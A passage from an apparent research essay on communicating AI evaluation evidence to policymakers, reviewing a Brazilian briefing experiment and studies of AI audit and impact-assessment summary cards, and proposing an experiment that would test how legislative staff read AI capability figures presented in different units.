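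About 32% of the towns in the uninvited group sent the letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a town would send them by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so an invitation alone raised the chance by about four points. Sending letters is cheaper and easier than regulating AI, and some mayors may have acted because they learned that the letters existed, regardless of the evidence for them. The experiment shows that a briefing can change policy, but the session presented the research in only one way, so the results don't show which units a briefing should use.

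### Summary cards for AI evidence

Several groups have designed one-page summaries of AI evidence, usually called cards. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one to accompany the results of an AI evaluation. It would state who did the evaluation, what they covered, which methods they used, what access they had to the model, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the work. The team based the design on interviews, earlier research and an analysis of existing reports, most of which left out important details such as conflicts of interest. They did not test whether the card changes how anyone reads a result.

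Spohn's experiment gives some reason to doubt that an audit card would change a legislator's decision, even if it supplied the missing conditions. Officials in the experiment saw the evaluation method, sample size and statistical significance but gave all three little weight, and based their choices mainly on the size of the effect. It might work better to put the most important condition in the same sentence as the figure, as in "succeeded in half of its attempts, in a test the company ran on its own model".

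In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested a card that summarises the risks and benefits of a particular use of AI. The 235 participants were AI developers, compliance experts and members of the US public. Each read either the card or a full impact assessment report, then wrote an email supporting or opposing the proposed system. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

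The result is encouraging for people who brief busy readers, and writing an email for or against a proposal is close to what a legislator's assistant does. But the card was much shorter than the report, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the card's design from the benefit of having less to read. Comparing the card with a plain one-page summary would have been a harder test. The study also didn't vary the size of the risks, so it didn't test magnitude sensitivity.

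### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have given legislators or their staff the same AI figure in different units and compared their responses. The test outlined above for the public uses a separate group for each version, so it would need more officials than most researchers can recruit. Having each person judge several figures, as Toma and Bell did, would be more practical.

Staff might read about eight AI systems of different ability. Four would be described by their time horizon, such as 16 hours at 50% success, and four by a failure rate in everyday terms, such as "fails about one in eleven tasks that take a person an hour". Researchers would randomize which systems each person saw in which form.

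As in the test for the public, participants would estimate how many tasks each system would fail. They would also say how much of a fixed budget an agency should spend on people to check the system's work. The researchers would compare how steeply the answers rise with the failure rate for each form of the figure. Separate questions would cover trust in the figure and in the evaluator.

Toma and Bell had two answers per person for each layout, and their estimates of an aid's effect had a standard error of about 0.08. With that error, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a change in elasticity of about 0.22. With four answers per person for each unit and similar noise, the smallest change that a study of about 190 officials could detect would be about 0.16 at best. *Policymakers Lab* describes a suitable panel that the University of Warwick already runs, in which public servants and politicians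 answer short online surveys for researchers.

A second stage could follow the Brazilian experiment and measure what legislators do. Researchers would send different versions of a real briefing to committee offices, randomizing by office because colleagues share papers. They would then check the public record for members who cite the figure, and count how many repeat its success rate and date correctly. Many offices would never open the briefing. In Brazil, only 38% of mayors came to the session. If the same share of offices opened the briefing, the average effect across all offices would be 38% of the effect among readers, and researchers would need about seven times as many offices to detect it as they would if every office opened the briefing.
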